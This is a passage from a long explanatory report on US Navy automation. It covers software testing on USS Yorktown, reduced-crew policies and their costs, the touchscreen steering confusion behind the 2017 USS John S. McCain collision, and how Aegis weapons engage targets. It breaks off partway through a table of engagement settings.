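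The report of 19 September predated the failure, but its approval on 17 October came 26 days afterward and is harder to excuse. Officials may have felt they were approving a finished assessment of a period that had ended in June. But the report was meant to help the Navy decide whether to install similar controls on the other cruisers, and the control system failure that had just shut down Yorktown's engines was relevant to that decision. Giffin's command had forwarded the report, and Giffin wrote his memo a week after the approval. In October 1997, Nextgov quoted the assessment's claim that Smart Ship reduced work "while maintaining combat readiness and safety", in a story that did not mention the failure. By the time DiGiorgio's article appeared, the Navy had already awarded the contract for the other cruisers.

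*Smooth seas* (Dalcher, 2000), an IEEE case study, blames "blind reliance on Smart technology". "Blind" does not describe Rushton, who said that his team knew such events were possible, had done a reasonable analysis of the risks, and did nothing that seemed to endanger the crew. He also argued against judging Yorktown as a production system. That is fair to the crew and the engineers, but it weakens the case for copying the ship. If Yorktown's software was too unfinished to judge by production standards, its success on patrol was also weak evidence that a production system would work.

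### Was it worth going to sea with a prototype?

DiGiorgio called it costly and naive to install a control system on a warship and solve the problems along the way, and he wanted more engineering beforehand. Madsen, who had commanded USS Rushmore, the amphibious ship in the parallel trial, replied in Proceedings that many of DiGiorgio's individual observations were right but that he had missed the point. Madsen argued that engineers solve problems faster under pressure from a working fleet, though this means accepting a series of imperfect prototypes. He preferred a plan that was 80 per cent right today to one that was 99 per cent right in 20 years.

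Madsen had a point about what engineers can learn from ships. Yorktown's crew found faults that might have stayed hidden in a laboratory, and the worst known failure happened in peacetime, near the ship's home waters, when the builder was easy to reach. But CAE's usual schedule was about three years, and nobody was proposing to wait 20. A few tests that take days would have revealed a good deal about this fault.

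The easiest test is to enter values likely to cause errors in every field that a sailor can edit. Zero is one of the first values a software tester tries, along with blanks, negative numbers and very large numbers. If SMCS had, hypothetically, 2,000 editable fields and a tester tried five bad values in each, one person could make the 10,000 entries in about 28 hours at ten seconds each, using a test computer ashore. Lotz recommends the same kind of test and adds that proper software maintenance would have revealed that sailors were editing the database directly.

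A second test would be to crash one terminal on purpose, then the database, then the whole network, and see whether the engines keep running. This is more useful than hunting for individual bad values because it shows how far any fault can spread, even one nobody has thought of. Rushton's team already knew that the input checks were missing, but they may not have known that a single bad entry could take down every console. The crew could have done the test alongside a pier, then practised restarting the engines with all the screens dark.

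The two earlier losses of propulsion were also a reason to check the code more carefully. After the first buffer overflow, CAE's programmers could have searched for other places where bad data might cause one. They may have done so, since the Navy kept changing the software until May 1997, but if they did, they missed at least one such place.

After the September failure, the Navy trained SMCS administrators to bypass a bad data field and change the value. Sweigard also mentioned changes to prevent a repeat, without describing them. GCN's *It's a smart lesson* (1998), an editorial, argued that designers who use commercial products have to protect users from themselves, and expected later Smart Ships to benefit from the incident. Lotz objected that training sailors to avoid a zero is not a reasonable safeguard on a warship, where they may be under extreme stress. At the end of 1998, more than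 a year after the failure, Yorktown was still running an early version of SMCS that CAE called obsolete, and the Navy's Osprey-class minehunters were also running an early version.

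## Did smaller crews save money and keep ships ready?

Smaller crews saved the US Navy some pay, but maintenance on the same types of ship eventually cost more than the Navy had saved. In 2010 the Navy concluded that its cost-cutting had harmed its surface ships, and it began to put sailors back. The smaller crews' share of the harm is uncertain, because ships were also deploying for longer and getting less help from repair shops ashore. New machines replaced only some of the sailors who were removed, and the Navy cut many of the others by changing the numbers in a formula.

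### How the Navy works out a crew

The Navy calculates how many enlisted sailors a ship needs by adding up hours of work. Its analysts go aboard and estimate the weekly time at sea for standing watch, maintaining equipment and every other task. They do this once for battle stations, which a crew must be able to hold for up to 24 hours, and once for the lower state of alert on a tense deployment, and they use the larger workload. A computer model then divides the hours by the productive hours that one sailor is supposed to work:

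sailors needed = weekly hours of work ÷ productive hours per sailor

Suppose a ship has 20,000 hours of work a week. It needs about 333 sailors if each works 60 hours, about 299 at 67 hours, and about 286 at 70 hours. Raising the workweek from 60 to 70 hours therefore cuts the crew by 47 on paper, without adding equipment or reducing the work.

The Navy made a change of this kind in February 2002, when it raised its standard week from 67 to 70 hours. According to GAO's *Military Readiness* (2010), it also cut two allowances that it adds to the time for a job. The allowance for fetching and returning tools and manuals fell from 30 per cent to 15, and the one for fatigue and interruptions fell from 20 per cent to between 2 and 8. If the Navy applies one on top of the other, the time allotted for a repair with 10 hours of hands-on work fell from 15.6 hours to about 12. For repairs, these cuts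 matter more than the longer week. Their effect on a whole crew is smaller, because they don't change the hours spent on watch.

Navy officials told GAO that they had changed the standards to lower the requirement to the number of posts the Navy was already funding. Ships had long sailed with fewer sailors than the formula called for, so the officials thought the formula was too generous. They may have been right, but a ship can also sail short-handed because its sailors work longer hours or leave jobs undone, and the Navy had not done the analysis needed to tell which was happening. The officials also cited a 2001 study by the Center for Naval Analyses, but it used data from a single ship and warned against using that data to lengthen the workweek on others. Navy auditors criticised the changes in 2005. The Navy replied that it had asked for money for a proper study, but GAO found no sign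 of one by April 2010.

The calculation also left out work in port. The Navy had long assumed that ships are busier at sea, so a crew big enough for sea would be big enough for port. Officers and senior sailors on 11 ships told GAO that port work was growing because they had to post more guards against terrorism and repair shops ashore had fewer people. Meanwhile, many of the crew were away on leave or on courses. CNA has criticised the method more broadly, because the Navy's analysts take a ship's technology as given and use decades-old assumptions about working hours, so they may miss a better mix of people and machines.

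### What optimal manning removed

Optimal manning was the Navy's programme for sailing existing ships with smaller crews. A 1999 Navy training strategy defined the term as enough people for all of a ship's missions, "no more and no less", with a properly trained sailor in every post. *Impact of Manning and Infrastructure Initiatives on the Surface Navy*, a CNA study by Rodney, Bowes and colleagues (2009), describes the main trial, which ran on the destroyer USS Milius from June 2001 to October 2002. The crew suggested ways to save work, most of them cheap changes to rules, procedures and technology, and the ship operated satisfactorily with 235 enlisted sailors.

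In 2004 the Navy applied the lessons from Milius and from a cruiser, USS Mobile Bay, to other ships. It merged several watch posts into one, and in normal conditions at sea it no longer posted lookouts on the port and starboard sides. Together with the new formula, this changed the average number of enlisted sailors per ship as follows, according to GAO:

| | Cruisers, 2001 | Cruisers, 2009 | Destroyers, 2001 | Destroyers, 2009 |
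|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required by the formula | 383 | 301 | 324 | 259 |
| Funded | 345 | 295 | 292 | 251 |
| Assigned | 342 | 291 | 290 | 240 |

Crews on cruisers and destroyers shrank by about 50 sailors per ship, but the number of required posts fell by even more. The share of required posts filled therefore rose, so by that measure the ships looked better manned after the cuts. Between 2001 and 2009, the share rose from 89 to 97 per cent on cruisers and from 90 to 93 per cent on destroyers.

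The Milius trial was fairly weak evidence for cuts on this scale. It lasted 16 months, long enough to show that 235 people can run a destroyer but not how its pumps and paint would hold up over a decade. A crew whose ideas are on trial may also work harder than an ordinary one. By March 2009, early destroyers like Milius had an average of 241 enlisted sailors, only six more than the trial crew. The Navy also did not meet the strategy's training condition. Rodney and colleagues found that ships had only 65 to 70 per cent of the specially qualified sailors they were supposed to have, about the same as before the cuts.

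Their figures for cruisers, which differ somewhat from GAO's, suggest that automation had little to do with how the Navy distributed the cuts. In 2002 the Navy required 336 enlisted sailors on a cruiser without Smart Ship equipment and 316 on one with it. By March 2009 it was funding 295 posts on both kinds, although the formula still called for 13 more on ships without the equipment. Either the equipment was no longer saving much work, or the cruisers without it were short of people. Mobile Bay had received Smart Ship equipment in 2001, the year its trial began, so some of the lessons the Navy applied to unautomated cruisers came from an automated one.

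Optimal manning was only one of the Navy's cost-saving measures. The Navy also planned to remove 2,313 pay and personnel clerks from 165 ships and hire 1,517 civilians to do the work ashore. It lowered the rank of nearly 5,000 posts in the surface force and lent sailors to the Army and Marine Corps. In 2003 it replaced a six-month course for new officers with a set of computer discs, saving about $50 million a year. Ship leaders told GAO that sailors and officers who had learned from computers needed more teaching when they came aboard, and that the smaller crews had fewer people to teach them.

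### Were the ships less ready?

By 2008, senior officers of the surface fleet believed that their ships were deteriorating, and they asked CNA to check. Rodney and colleagues found that reports of faulty equipment had increased, the maintenance backlog had grown (mostly in low-priority jobs), and ships were doing worse in air-defence exercises. But the Navy's formal readiness ratings had not fallen, and its inspections of ships' material condition showed no trend. Fault reports had risen as the crews of cruisers, destroyers and frigates shrank, but shore support was shrinking at the same time, so the researchers could not say how much each contributed.

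GAO found no clear trend in inspections or serious accidents either. From 2003 to 2007, inspectors judged a cruiser or destroyer unfit for sustained combat in 1 of 59 inspections. In 2008 and 2009, they did so in 6 of 26. GAO thought the numbers were too small to show a trend, which seems too cautious. If the seven failures had been randomly distributed among the 85 inspections, the chance of six or more falling in the last two years would have been about 0.3%. The chance is higher after accounting for picking those two years once the results were known, but it is still small.

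The timing of the decline fits the crew cuts. Sailors whose posts the Navy had abolished stayed aboard until their tours ended, so the cuts did not take full effect until 2008. But stricter inspectors or the Navy's other cost-cutting could instead explain the decline. The inspections may also understate it. Crews told GAO that ships used to prepare for an inspection by themselves and now needed people from other ships and from shore. Destroyers could also no longer staff two stations at once when taking on supplies at sea, so they had to sail close beside another ship for longer.

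Admiral John Harvey and the commander of the Pacific Fleet set up a panel, led by retired Vice Admiral Philip Balisle, to investigate. In its report, known as the Balisle review, the panel concluded that readiness was well below what reliable, sustained operations at sea require. This finding appears in *Fleet Readiness* (2010), the House Armed Services Committee's record of a July 2010 hearing, where Harvey said the Navy had let yearly savings "overtake our culture of operational effectiveness".

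He also said the fleet's deployed ships were ready, as their response to the earthquake in Haiti had shown. He described the bad trends as 20 years in the making, which would put their start about a decade before optimal manning. Gene Taylor, who chaired one of the two subcommittees, blamed small crews for missed maintenance, but he also blamed the Navy for economising on spare parts. According to GAO's *Military Readiness* (2012), the Navy itself concluded in 2010 that its efficiency measures had reduced its ships' readiness and expected service lives.

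### Did the Navy save money?

GAO's *Navy Force Structure* (2017) compared the yearly cost of a ship in fiscal 2015 with the cost at the start of optimal manning, a period it dates from 2003 to 2012. *Navy Readiness* (Pendleton 2017), a GAO director's testimony to the Senate, gives the changes for each type of ship. The last column of the table, calculated from Pendleton's figures, shows the share of the rise in maintenance costs that smaller crews would have to have caused to cancel the saving in pay.

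| Type of ship | Personnel, $ million a year | Maintenance, $ million a year | Share that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruisers | −0.7 | +12.7 | 6% |
| Destroyers | −0.6 | +9.3 | 6% |
| Amphibious assault ships | −10.8 | +14.7 | 73% |
| Dock landing ships | +0.8 | +8.8 | no saving |
| Aircraft carriers | −14.6 | +41.0 | 36% |

Navy officials attributed the higher maintenance costs to smaller crews, longer deployments and other factors, and GAO did not isolate the effect of the crews. For destroyers and cruisers, on the 2015 figures, the saving would have been wiped out even if smaller crews had caused only a small part of the increase. For amphibious assault ships, smaller crews would have to have caused nearly three-quarters of the increase to wipe out the saving, so the Navy may well have saved money overall.

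But 2015 is a poor year for judging whether the cuts saved money, because the Navy had already restored some of the sailors and was still paying for years of neglected maintenance. At the $80,000 a year per sailor implied by GAO's 2003 estimates, a destroyer with 50 fewer sailors would have saved at least $4 million a year while the full cut lasted. To cancel out that saving, the crew cuts would have to have caused about half of the rise in maintenance costs, which is possible but far from certain.

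Busier schedules certainly contributed to equipment problems. The Navy had 333 ships in 1998 and 277 in 2017, but it kept about 100 deployed, so each ship spent more time away. Between 2009 and 2014, average daily reports of faulty equipment rose by 69 per cent for ships based in the United States and by 116 per cent for ships based overseas, which sail more and have less time for repairs. The Navy had cut crews in both groups, so the cuts do not readily explain why reports rose faster overseas. Reports also kept rising after 2010, when the Navy began to restore crews, though new sailors would have needed time to work through the repair backlog.

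In *The Size and Composition of Navy Ship Crews* (2017), GAO's podcast about the study, Pendleton said more bluntly that the Navy had cut crews to save money, "but it just didn't work out that way". The study supports a weaker claim, that total costs rose while crews were smaller.

A 2014 Navy study found that sailors did 90 hours of productive work a week instead of the 70 assumed in the formula, and were on duty for 108 hours instead of the 81 it allowed. At 90 hours each, the 286 sailors in the earlier illustration would do 25,740 hours of work a week, which would take 368 sailors working 70 hours each. Some of the extra work came from covering posts that the Navy had left empty, not from the formula.

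The Navy finished a new study of the working week in November 2018. In January 2019 it changed the formula and told its analysts to count work in port. The required crew then rose by 32 sailors, or about 10 per cent, for an Arleigh Burke destroyer and by 23 for a San Antonio-class amphibious ship. The destroyer's increase equals about half of the 65 enlisted posts the Navy had cut from the requirement between 2001 and 2009.

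### Ships designed for small crews

Optimal manning cut the crews of ships that the Navy had designed for more people. George Galdorisi and Scott Truver argued in Armed Forces Journal's *Head count* (2011) that the resulting crews were minimal, not optimal, because planners had mostly asked how many people they could take off an existing ship. They preferred the approach used for the Zumwalt-class destroyer, which grew out of the DD(X). Its designers started from a crew of zero and examined more than 18,000 tasks to find which needed a sailor. They checked the workload against a 60-hour battle and a 60-day operation, and arrived at a crew of 148.

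This was thorough, but it was still a prediction about a ship that nobody had sailed. The original goal for the DD(X) was to cut the crew by 60 to 70 per cent, which GAO estimated in 2003 could save about $18 billion over the lives of 32 ships. Cutting an Arleigh Burke's crew of 365 by that much would leave about 110 to 146 sailors, so the planned crew of 148 was already at the cautious end of the range. The Navy then bought only three ships. At GAO's estimated saving per ship, three would save about $1.7 billion, or somewhat more in 2020 prices. By December 2018, the Navy had raised its estimate of the cost of operating and supporting the three by $3.5 billion.

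Pendleton said in the podcast that crews tend to grow as the Navy gets to know a new ship. The Littoral Combat Ship, a small, fast warship for coastal waters, began with a core crew of 40, which the Navy later raised to 50. According to GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding*, from 2020, the fleet planned to spend another $225 million on extra sailors for the class, partly so that crews could do necessary maintenance. The Navy had planned for contractors to do most of the maintenance, so it had not bought the technical documents that its own people would need. Harvey had warned in 2010 against expecting the ship to behave like a destroyer, which may be fair as a judgement of how it fights, but someone still has to repair a ship with few sailors. *Reduced Manning*, a reference page on GlobalSecurity.org, notes that shore staff and contractors often take over work that a larger crew would have done.

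GAO also compared the Navy's first estimates of operating and support costs for six classes with its estimates in December 2018, adjusting for the number of ships:

| Class | First estimate, $ billion | 2018 estimate, $ billion | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Littoral Combat Ship | 38.0 | 60.7 | 60% |
| Ford-class aircraft carrier | 77.3 | 123.1 | 59% |
| America-class amphibious assault ship | 17.2 | 26.7 | 55% |
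| Zumwalt-class destroyer | 6.8 | 10.4 | 53% |
| San Antonio-class amphibious ship | 68.4 | 93.0 | 36% |
| Virginia-class submarine | 90.2 | 114.4 | 27% |

The Navy counted on technology to reduce the crews of the first four classes, and the estimates for those classes grew the most. Six classes are too few to prove much, and the two groups overlap somewhat because the Navy also drew on Smart Ship when designing the San Antonio class. Up to a fifth of the total growth may come from a change in accounting. Still, the pattern fits what we would expect if designers had overestimated how much work the machines would save. Program officials told GAO that larger crews were one reason for the growth.

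To allow smaller crews on two amphibious assault ships, USS Makin Island and USS America, the Navy looked for a highly automated commercial machinery control system to run 92 per cent of the systems on board. The program office checked the manufacturer's reliability tests. In March 2009, Navy inspectors found so many false alarms on Makin Island that they thought sailors would learn to ignore them, and that the ship would need more sailors to monitor its systems.

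The Navy accepted the ship anyway and handed it to the fleet without correcting the problems. On its first deployment, equipment overheated and the ship lost electrical power several times. The manufacturer's generic manual did not tell the crew enough to trace and repair faults. By the time the Navy received USS America, 9 of the 28 critical components in the control hardware were obsolete. Repairs on the two ships and a third cost more than $90 million. As on Yorktown, the crew had to rely on a still-unverified system, but this time inspectors had already described the faults.

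Some foreign designs have equally small crews. Japan's Mogami-class frigates sail with about 90 people, although they are smaller than an Arleigh Burke. The first entered service in 2022, too recently to show whether so few sailors can keep the ships in good condition. The full effect of crew cuts on American destroyers took about six years to appear.

### Crew shortages since 2020

Ships can still be short of sailors after the Navy raises its crewing requirement. In 2021 GAO reported that the Navy routinely assigned fewer sailors to its ships than its own workload studies called for. In November 2023 the Navy had 70,705 enlisted sailors available for its carriers, surface ships and submarines, 13,674 fewer than it said it needed, according to The Columbian's *Sailor shortage is undermining Navy's ability to keep ships combat ready*, a news story that cites GAO. That shortage, about 16 per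 cent, was roughly as large as the cut that optimal manning and the new formula had made on cruisers and destroyers.

The shortage of skills may be larger than the Navy's own figures show. The Navy measures how many sailors have the right skills and experience for their posts, but GAO's *Navy Readiness* (April 2024) found that the Navy counted some junior sailors as filling senior posts. GAO's *Navy Readiness* (September 2024) added that the Navy did not track how many sailors were assigned to a ship but unavailable, for example because another ship had borrowed them.

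The September report surveyed executive officers on 232 ships and submarines, and 91 per cent responded, so the results are unlikely to reflect only the ships with the most complaints. Sixty-three per cent had trouble completing repairs at sea with the sailors they had, and 75 per cent said that sailors found repairs difficult when they had to rely on the available classroom training. More sailors would therefore solve only part of the problem. GAO's *Navy Ships*, which counts 149 non-nuclear surface ships in the battle fleet in November 2024, still lists too few qualified maintenance staff, missing spare parts and postponed repairs among the Navy's persistent difficulties.

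Shortages of this kind can also make a ship unsafe to steer through traffic. According to GAO, they contributed to the fatal collisions of 2017. In one of these, the destroyer USS John S. McCain hit a tanker near Singapore, and ten of the destroyer's sailors died.

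## How did USS John S. McCain's crew lose control of working steering?

USS John S. McCain had working steering when it hit a tanker near Singapore on 21 August 2017. A sailor had accidentally moved control of the rudders from one console to the one beside it, and nobody on the bridge noticed. While the crew tried to regain steering, they also mistakenly slowed only one of the two propellers, and the ship swung left into the tanker's path. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

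### How the bridge system worked

The ship had a touchscreen system made by Northrop Grumman, the Integrated Bridge and Navigation System (IBNS). USS John Paul Jones was the first destroyer to sail with one, in 2011. Miller, Rose and colleagues, who reconstructed the accident for the newsroom ProPublica in late 2019, write that a dozen or more sailors could crowd a traditional bridge, and that the new system would let as few as three navigate the ship.

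Sailors can steer from several places on the bridge and from a backup station in the stern, called aft steering. The helmsman can also keep the wheel while the "lee helmsman", at the next console, controls the engines. In computer-assisted mode, the sailors at both consoles have to press a button to transfer steering. In backup manual mode, the software automatically makes steering available to the other stations, and a sailor at any of them can take it without confirmation. In battle, this lets the sailors aft take over if a missile destroys the bridge.

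McCain had two propeller shafts, each with its own throttle on the screen. Sailors can link, or "gang", the throttles so that moving one moves the other, or separate them to run the shafts at different speeds, which helps turn the ship in a tight space. The crew had to move control of each shaft to another console separately, and the throttles became unlinked in the process.

### A crew that distrusted its controls

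In 2016, McCain became the first ship in the Japan-based Seventh Fleet to receive the system. According to Miller and colleagues, the software soon began to crash when combining radar images with data from the navigation computer. Technicians who came aboard in January 2017 could not reproduce the fault. In August, the system raised 63 alerts before the collision, about three a day. Most concerned steering, and the crew cleared most of the alerts quickly, usually by rebooting. The Navy had waived the requirement to have a specially trained technician on board because it had too few such technicians.

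Little of this reached the people who could have changed the design. McCain's officers had classed the IBNS as a major problem by March 2017, but a Navy database of problems with major ship systems contained no report mentioning it until 2018, so the lack of reports was poor evidence that the system worked well. The Navy did know of one flaw by 2014, when officials found that a component malfunctioned if it tracked more than 150 ships at once. They told sailors to delete some of the tracked ships.

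The captain, Commander Alfredo Sanchez, discussed the system with two other captains in Japan, and all three thought its automated functions were too complex for crowded waters. He often ordered backup manual mode instead, which was the opposite of automation bias. Months of false alarms had led him to turn off a working safeguard and had made a steering failure seem plausible.

### From 4.35 to 5.24 a.m.

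At about 4.35 a.m. the IBNS raised another false alarm, and Sanchez ordered the helmsman to switch to backup manual mode. He believed this gave him more direct control, but did not realise that any station could now take the steering by itself. The system manual on board was three years out of date.

The ship was approaching the Singapore Strait, one of the world's busiest shipping lanes, in complete darkness. At 5.19 Sanchez saw that the helmsman was having trouble holding the course while adjusting the speed. The helmsman had joined the Navy in February and had steered the ship alone only six times. He had been on lookout until he offered to take the wheel while another sailor got a meal. Sanchez ordered him to keep steering and the lee helmsman to take the throttles. The crew had not planned to split these duties and had seldom practised doing so.

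The sailors' supervisor, the boatswain's mate of the watch, used a drop-down menu on the helmsman's screen to transfer control of the port (left) shaft to the lee helm. Steering control moved there at about the same time. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that someone at the lee helm had probably taken it unintentionally, according to findings reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker. All three sailors denied touching anything that would have moved the steering, but the system's logs showed no malfunction. The logs are not perfect proof because the system keeps them itself, but neither the Navy nor the NTSB found any sign of a fault.

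On both consoles, a small box showed the name of the station in control, in green text slightly larger than the type in an ordinary document. Neither man noticed it. The helmsman turned the wheel a little to the left and then to the right, and the ship did not respond. At 5:20:39 he called out that he had lost steering.

By then the ship was beginning to turn left. According to the US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* of October 2017, the helmsman had been holding 1 to 4 degrees of right rudder to stay on course, and the transfer returned the rudders to the centre. The turn was gentle, but the throttles made it much worse.

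The helmsman's call had interrupted the boatswain's mate, who had to announce the emergency over the intercom before transferring control of the starboard (right) shaft. The lee helmsman later said that he leaned across and finished the transfer, but the helmsman remembered doing it himself. The lee helmsman also remembered ticking the box that links the throttles, but the investigators found that the throttles stayed separate. When the order came to slow to 10 knots, he believed he was slowing both shafts, but only the port shaft slowed. The starboard shaft stayed set to 20 knots for another 68 seconds, and the ship turned more than 45 degrees to the left.

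Sanchez remembered staring at an indicator that showed the rudders at zero. His second in command remembered wondering, "Why are we turning?" The indicator was correct, and a ship that turns hard with its rudders centred probably has an engine problem. But after so many steering alarms, both officers were thinking about the steering, and nobody was checking what the lee helmsman had done with the throttles.

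An officer then ordered aft steering to take over. The helm and the aft station each had a large red override button, and pressing either one gave control to that station. Many of the crew thought the button on the bridge sent steering aft. A sailor aft pressed the button there at 5:23:01 and got control. Seconds later, someone on the bridge, meaning to help, pressed the button there and took control back. The aft station regained control at 5:23:27.

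During these exchanges the rudders briefly swung hard left. The aft station was already set to 33 degrees left when it took control, according to the Naval Safety Command's later lessons-learned note, *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision*. The tanker, Alnic MC, struck the destroyer's port side at 5:23:58, which left the aft crew 31 seconds to correct the turn. At 20 knots, McCain would travel about twice its own length in that time.

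The NTSB concluded that pressing the override button on the bridge when the helmsman first called out would have restored steering and probably avoided the collision. The crew had more than two minutes to do it, but too many of them misunderstood what the button did.

The tanker's crew knew even less. According to *Collision Between Alnic MC and the USS John S McCain* (2018), by Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, the tanker's master saw the destroyer turn and assumed it would pass safely ahead. McCain was not broadcasting its identity and position, as merchant ships do, and its crew did not warn nearby ships by radio about its steering problem. The US Navy's report says that neither ship tried to contact the other by radio, but the tanker's voyage recorder shows that the master tried to call McCain at about 5.21 and got no answer. The NTSB thought he could not have recognised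 the danger in time.

### Was it the sailors or the design?

According to the US Navy's report, the collision happened because the crew lost track of the situation after making mistakes with the controls, broke the international rules for avoiding collisions, and did not know the steering and propulsion system well enough. The Navy's announcement of the report, *Navy Releases Collision Report for USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain* (2017), is harsher, attributing the collision mainly to "complacency, over-confidence and lack of procedural compliance".

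The NTSB's announcement *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) gives the probable cause as the Navy's poor oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. The crew's confusion, their failure to follow the emergency procedure for lost steering, and the use of backup manual mode contributed. The NTSB also found that the touchscreen design "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision". It did not include the design in its statement of probable cause, so saying that it blamed the touchscreen for the accident would be an exaggeration.

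The two accounts mostly fit together. Both conclude that the steering worked, that someone transferred it by mistake, and that the crew did not know the system. A sailor can make an error that better training would have prevented and that a better screen would have prevented too:

| Error | What a better-trained crew could have done | What a better design could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Steering moved to the lee helm | Divided the controls earlier, in open water | Required both sailors to confirm |
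| Nobody saw where the steering was | Checked the station name on the screen | Made the name much more prominent |
| Only one shaft slowed | Checked both shafts after the order | Shown the mismatch to everyone nearby |
| Two stations used the override | Known which way the button moves control | Made the button's effect obvious |

But the Navy's emphasis on "procedural compliance" conflicts with one of the NTSB's findings. The written procedures on McCain's bridge did not describe how to transfer control between stations, so the sailors could not have followed them when they made the transfer. The criticism is fairer on other points. Sanchez's own standing orders required a radio warning if the ship lost steering, and he had rejected advice to bring in the larger, specially qualified team that the Navy uses for entering port. He wanted to let his crew sleep longer. Although this did not justify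 his decision, his worry was reasonable, since the NTSB found that the sailors on the bridge, particularly the lee helmsman, were acutely fatigued.

The crew lacked people who understood the consoles. More people would not necessarily have helped, since fourteen watchstanders were already on the bridge and the system was designed for three. The lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate had come from the cruiser USS Antietam, which had different controls, to fill gaps in McCain's crew. Chief Petty Officer Jeffery Butler, who was responsible for training them, had cleared them without the proper instruction and had received no more than an hour of it himself.

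The Navy's own documents also disagree about the design. Three days after the date on its collision report, the US Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017) found that the Navy had not modernised ships' bridges as integrated control rooms. Miller and colleagues report that the review also described "known vulnerabilities" in how the IBNS shifted steering and thrust, and said that designers tended to add automation to save money without considering its effect on the operators. In 2019 a Navy spokesman still maintained that the system had not played a major role. That is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's finding, or with the fact that the Naval Safety Command later listed the system's design among the failures.

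After the collision, the Navy warned every destroyer captain that the system's flexibility could lead to an "inadvertent transfer of control". It told them to divide steering and speed between two sailors whenever they used the IBNS. Sanchez had given the same order on the night of the collision, though too late and too close to other ships. Even after this warning, an admiral recommended him for court-martial in January 2018. The Navy charged him with homicide but dropped the charge, and he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. Butler also pleaded guilty to dereliction, partly for failing to understand the system. Nobody responsible for developing or installing the system is known to have faced consequences.

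Blaming the sailors does little to prevent the next accident, because even rare mistakes recur across a fleet. Suppose a crew transfers steering by mistake once in every 500 times it divides the controls. If 30 destroyers divide the controls once a day, their crews would make about 22 such mistakes a year. Most would be harmless, and each would look like one sailor's carelessness. Better training can reduce the number, but the Navy has to train every new sailor and retrain those who change ships. A change to the console protects all of them, although it takes much longer to install.

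### How far has the Navy gone back to levers?

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the Navy. It wanted destroyers with the IBNS to stay in computer-assisted mode except in emergencies, which would restore the two-person confirmation. It also wanted written procedures for moving control between stations, instructions for linking and separating the throttles, and for sailors to prove they could do these things before standing watch. The other recommendations covered radio warnings, the standards for rest that apply to civilian mariners, and a published standard for designing marine equipment around its users.

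When the Navy surveyed its crews, they overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls, according to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019). Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who oversaw shipbuilding programs, said the most common request was "just give us the throttles that we can use". He called the controls "overly complex" and said that shipbuilders had a lot of influence over bridge design because the Navy did not require a particular specification. The article gives no numbers for the survey, and sailors answering after a fatal accident might have been especially wary of touchscreens. Still, the mechanical controls they asked for would have addressed one of the errors on McCain.

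Anyone standing nearby can see when two levers are in different positions, and a lock can hold the new throttles together, as a Navy spokeswoman told Schogol, a reporter for the military news site Task & Purpose. Physical throttles would have made it much harder to slow one shaft by accident, but they would not have kept steering control at the helm. McCain's helmsman already had a physical wheel, but for more than two minutes it did not control the steering. Preventing a mistaken transfer of steering depends on the confirmation step, clearer screens and practice.

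The Navy planned to install the first throttles in the summer of 2020. That May, it ordered $27.4 million of bridge systems, throttle kits and engineering work from Northrop Grumman, according to Army Recognition's *Northrop Grumman to procure integrated bridge and navigation systems for Arleigh Burke* (2020). Miller and colleagues reported a seven-year plan to refit 32 existing destroyers, which would end around late 2026. The Navy does not appear to have published how many ships it has converted.

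The Navy's training announcements suggest gradual progress. Two articles titled *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit* (Sullivan, January 2023; Sullivan, June 2023) describe crews practising at a Navy laboratory in Philadelphia. Sailors from USS Mitscher and USS Mahan went there in November 2022, and a crew from USS Fitzgerald followed in May 2023. Fitzgerald, which had been in a separate fatal collision two months before McCain's, did not yet have the new version and was expected to receive it the next year.

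The Navy has since begun to install different software, which it first developed for aircraft carriers and which its own engineers manage. USS Delbert D. Black was the first destroyer chosen to receive it, according to a Navy news article about the crew's training (Ell, 2025). The Navy hopes to standardise its ships' controls this way. But in May 2025 the Philadelphia engineers were still supporting the IBNS and an older bridge system as well. Until the conversion is complete, a sailor who moves to another destroyer may have to learn unfamiliar controls, as McCain's lee helmsman did.

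## How much can a ship's weapons decide on their own?

Aegis missiles and the guns that protect a ship at close range can fire with no further human order, but only after the crew has put them in an automatic mode. Aegis crews normally keep that mode off until they expect a fight. The danger is that in an emergency, people may not know what their next order will make the weapon do, much as nobody on McCain's bridge noticed which console controlled the rudders.

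### From detection to firing

Before a ship fires at something in the air, its crew or its computers have to settle what the object is, which ship should engage it and with which weapon, as Phillips explained in an article for Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory. On an Aegis ship, the sequence is roughly this:

1. The main radar finds the object and starts a track. It can follow more than 100 at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021).
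2. A computer called Command and Decision compares the track with rules that the crew has switched on.
3. The weapons control computer works out how and when to launch a missile.
4. A person gives the order to fire, or the computer does.
5. The ship guides the missile towards the target. In the last seconds, a separate radar beam lights up the target and the missile homes in on the reflection.

The Navy calls the rules "doctrine statements". They set out automatic actions for any target that meets certain conditions, according to a Navy training manual reproduced by Integrated Publishing. Real ones are secret, but an invented rule against low-flying missiles might look like this:

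```
if speed is above 250 metres a second
and altitude is below 100 metres
and the object is closing on this ship
and it has not answered IFF
then engage
```

The rule would exclude an airliner at cruising height. But a friendly jet returning low and fast with a broken IFF set would meet every condition, and a computer that fired at it would be following the rule correctly.

The officers and senior sailors who work with Aegis start writing the rules months before a deployment, and the captain approves them. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who visited the Navy's Aegis school in Dahlgren, Virginia, describes the process in *Army of None* (2018). When the ship reaches its operating area, the crew runs the rules with the weapons disabled to see whether anything nearby would trigger them. This is a sensible check, but peacetime traffic can't show how the rules would work in a battle.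 An operational test of Aegis can't cover every rule either, because crews keep writing new ones.

### The four settings

Scharre lists four settings for engaging a track. The last column gives the times he observed in the school's simulator.

| Setting | What the computer does | What a person has to do | Time to fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Supplies the track | Direct the engagement and fire | Well under a minute |
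| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the aiming and launch plan | Decide and fire | Less than half the manual time |
| Auto SM | Does more of the engagement | Take a deliberate action to fire | Not given |
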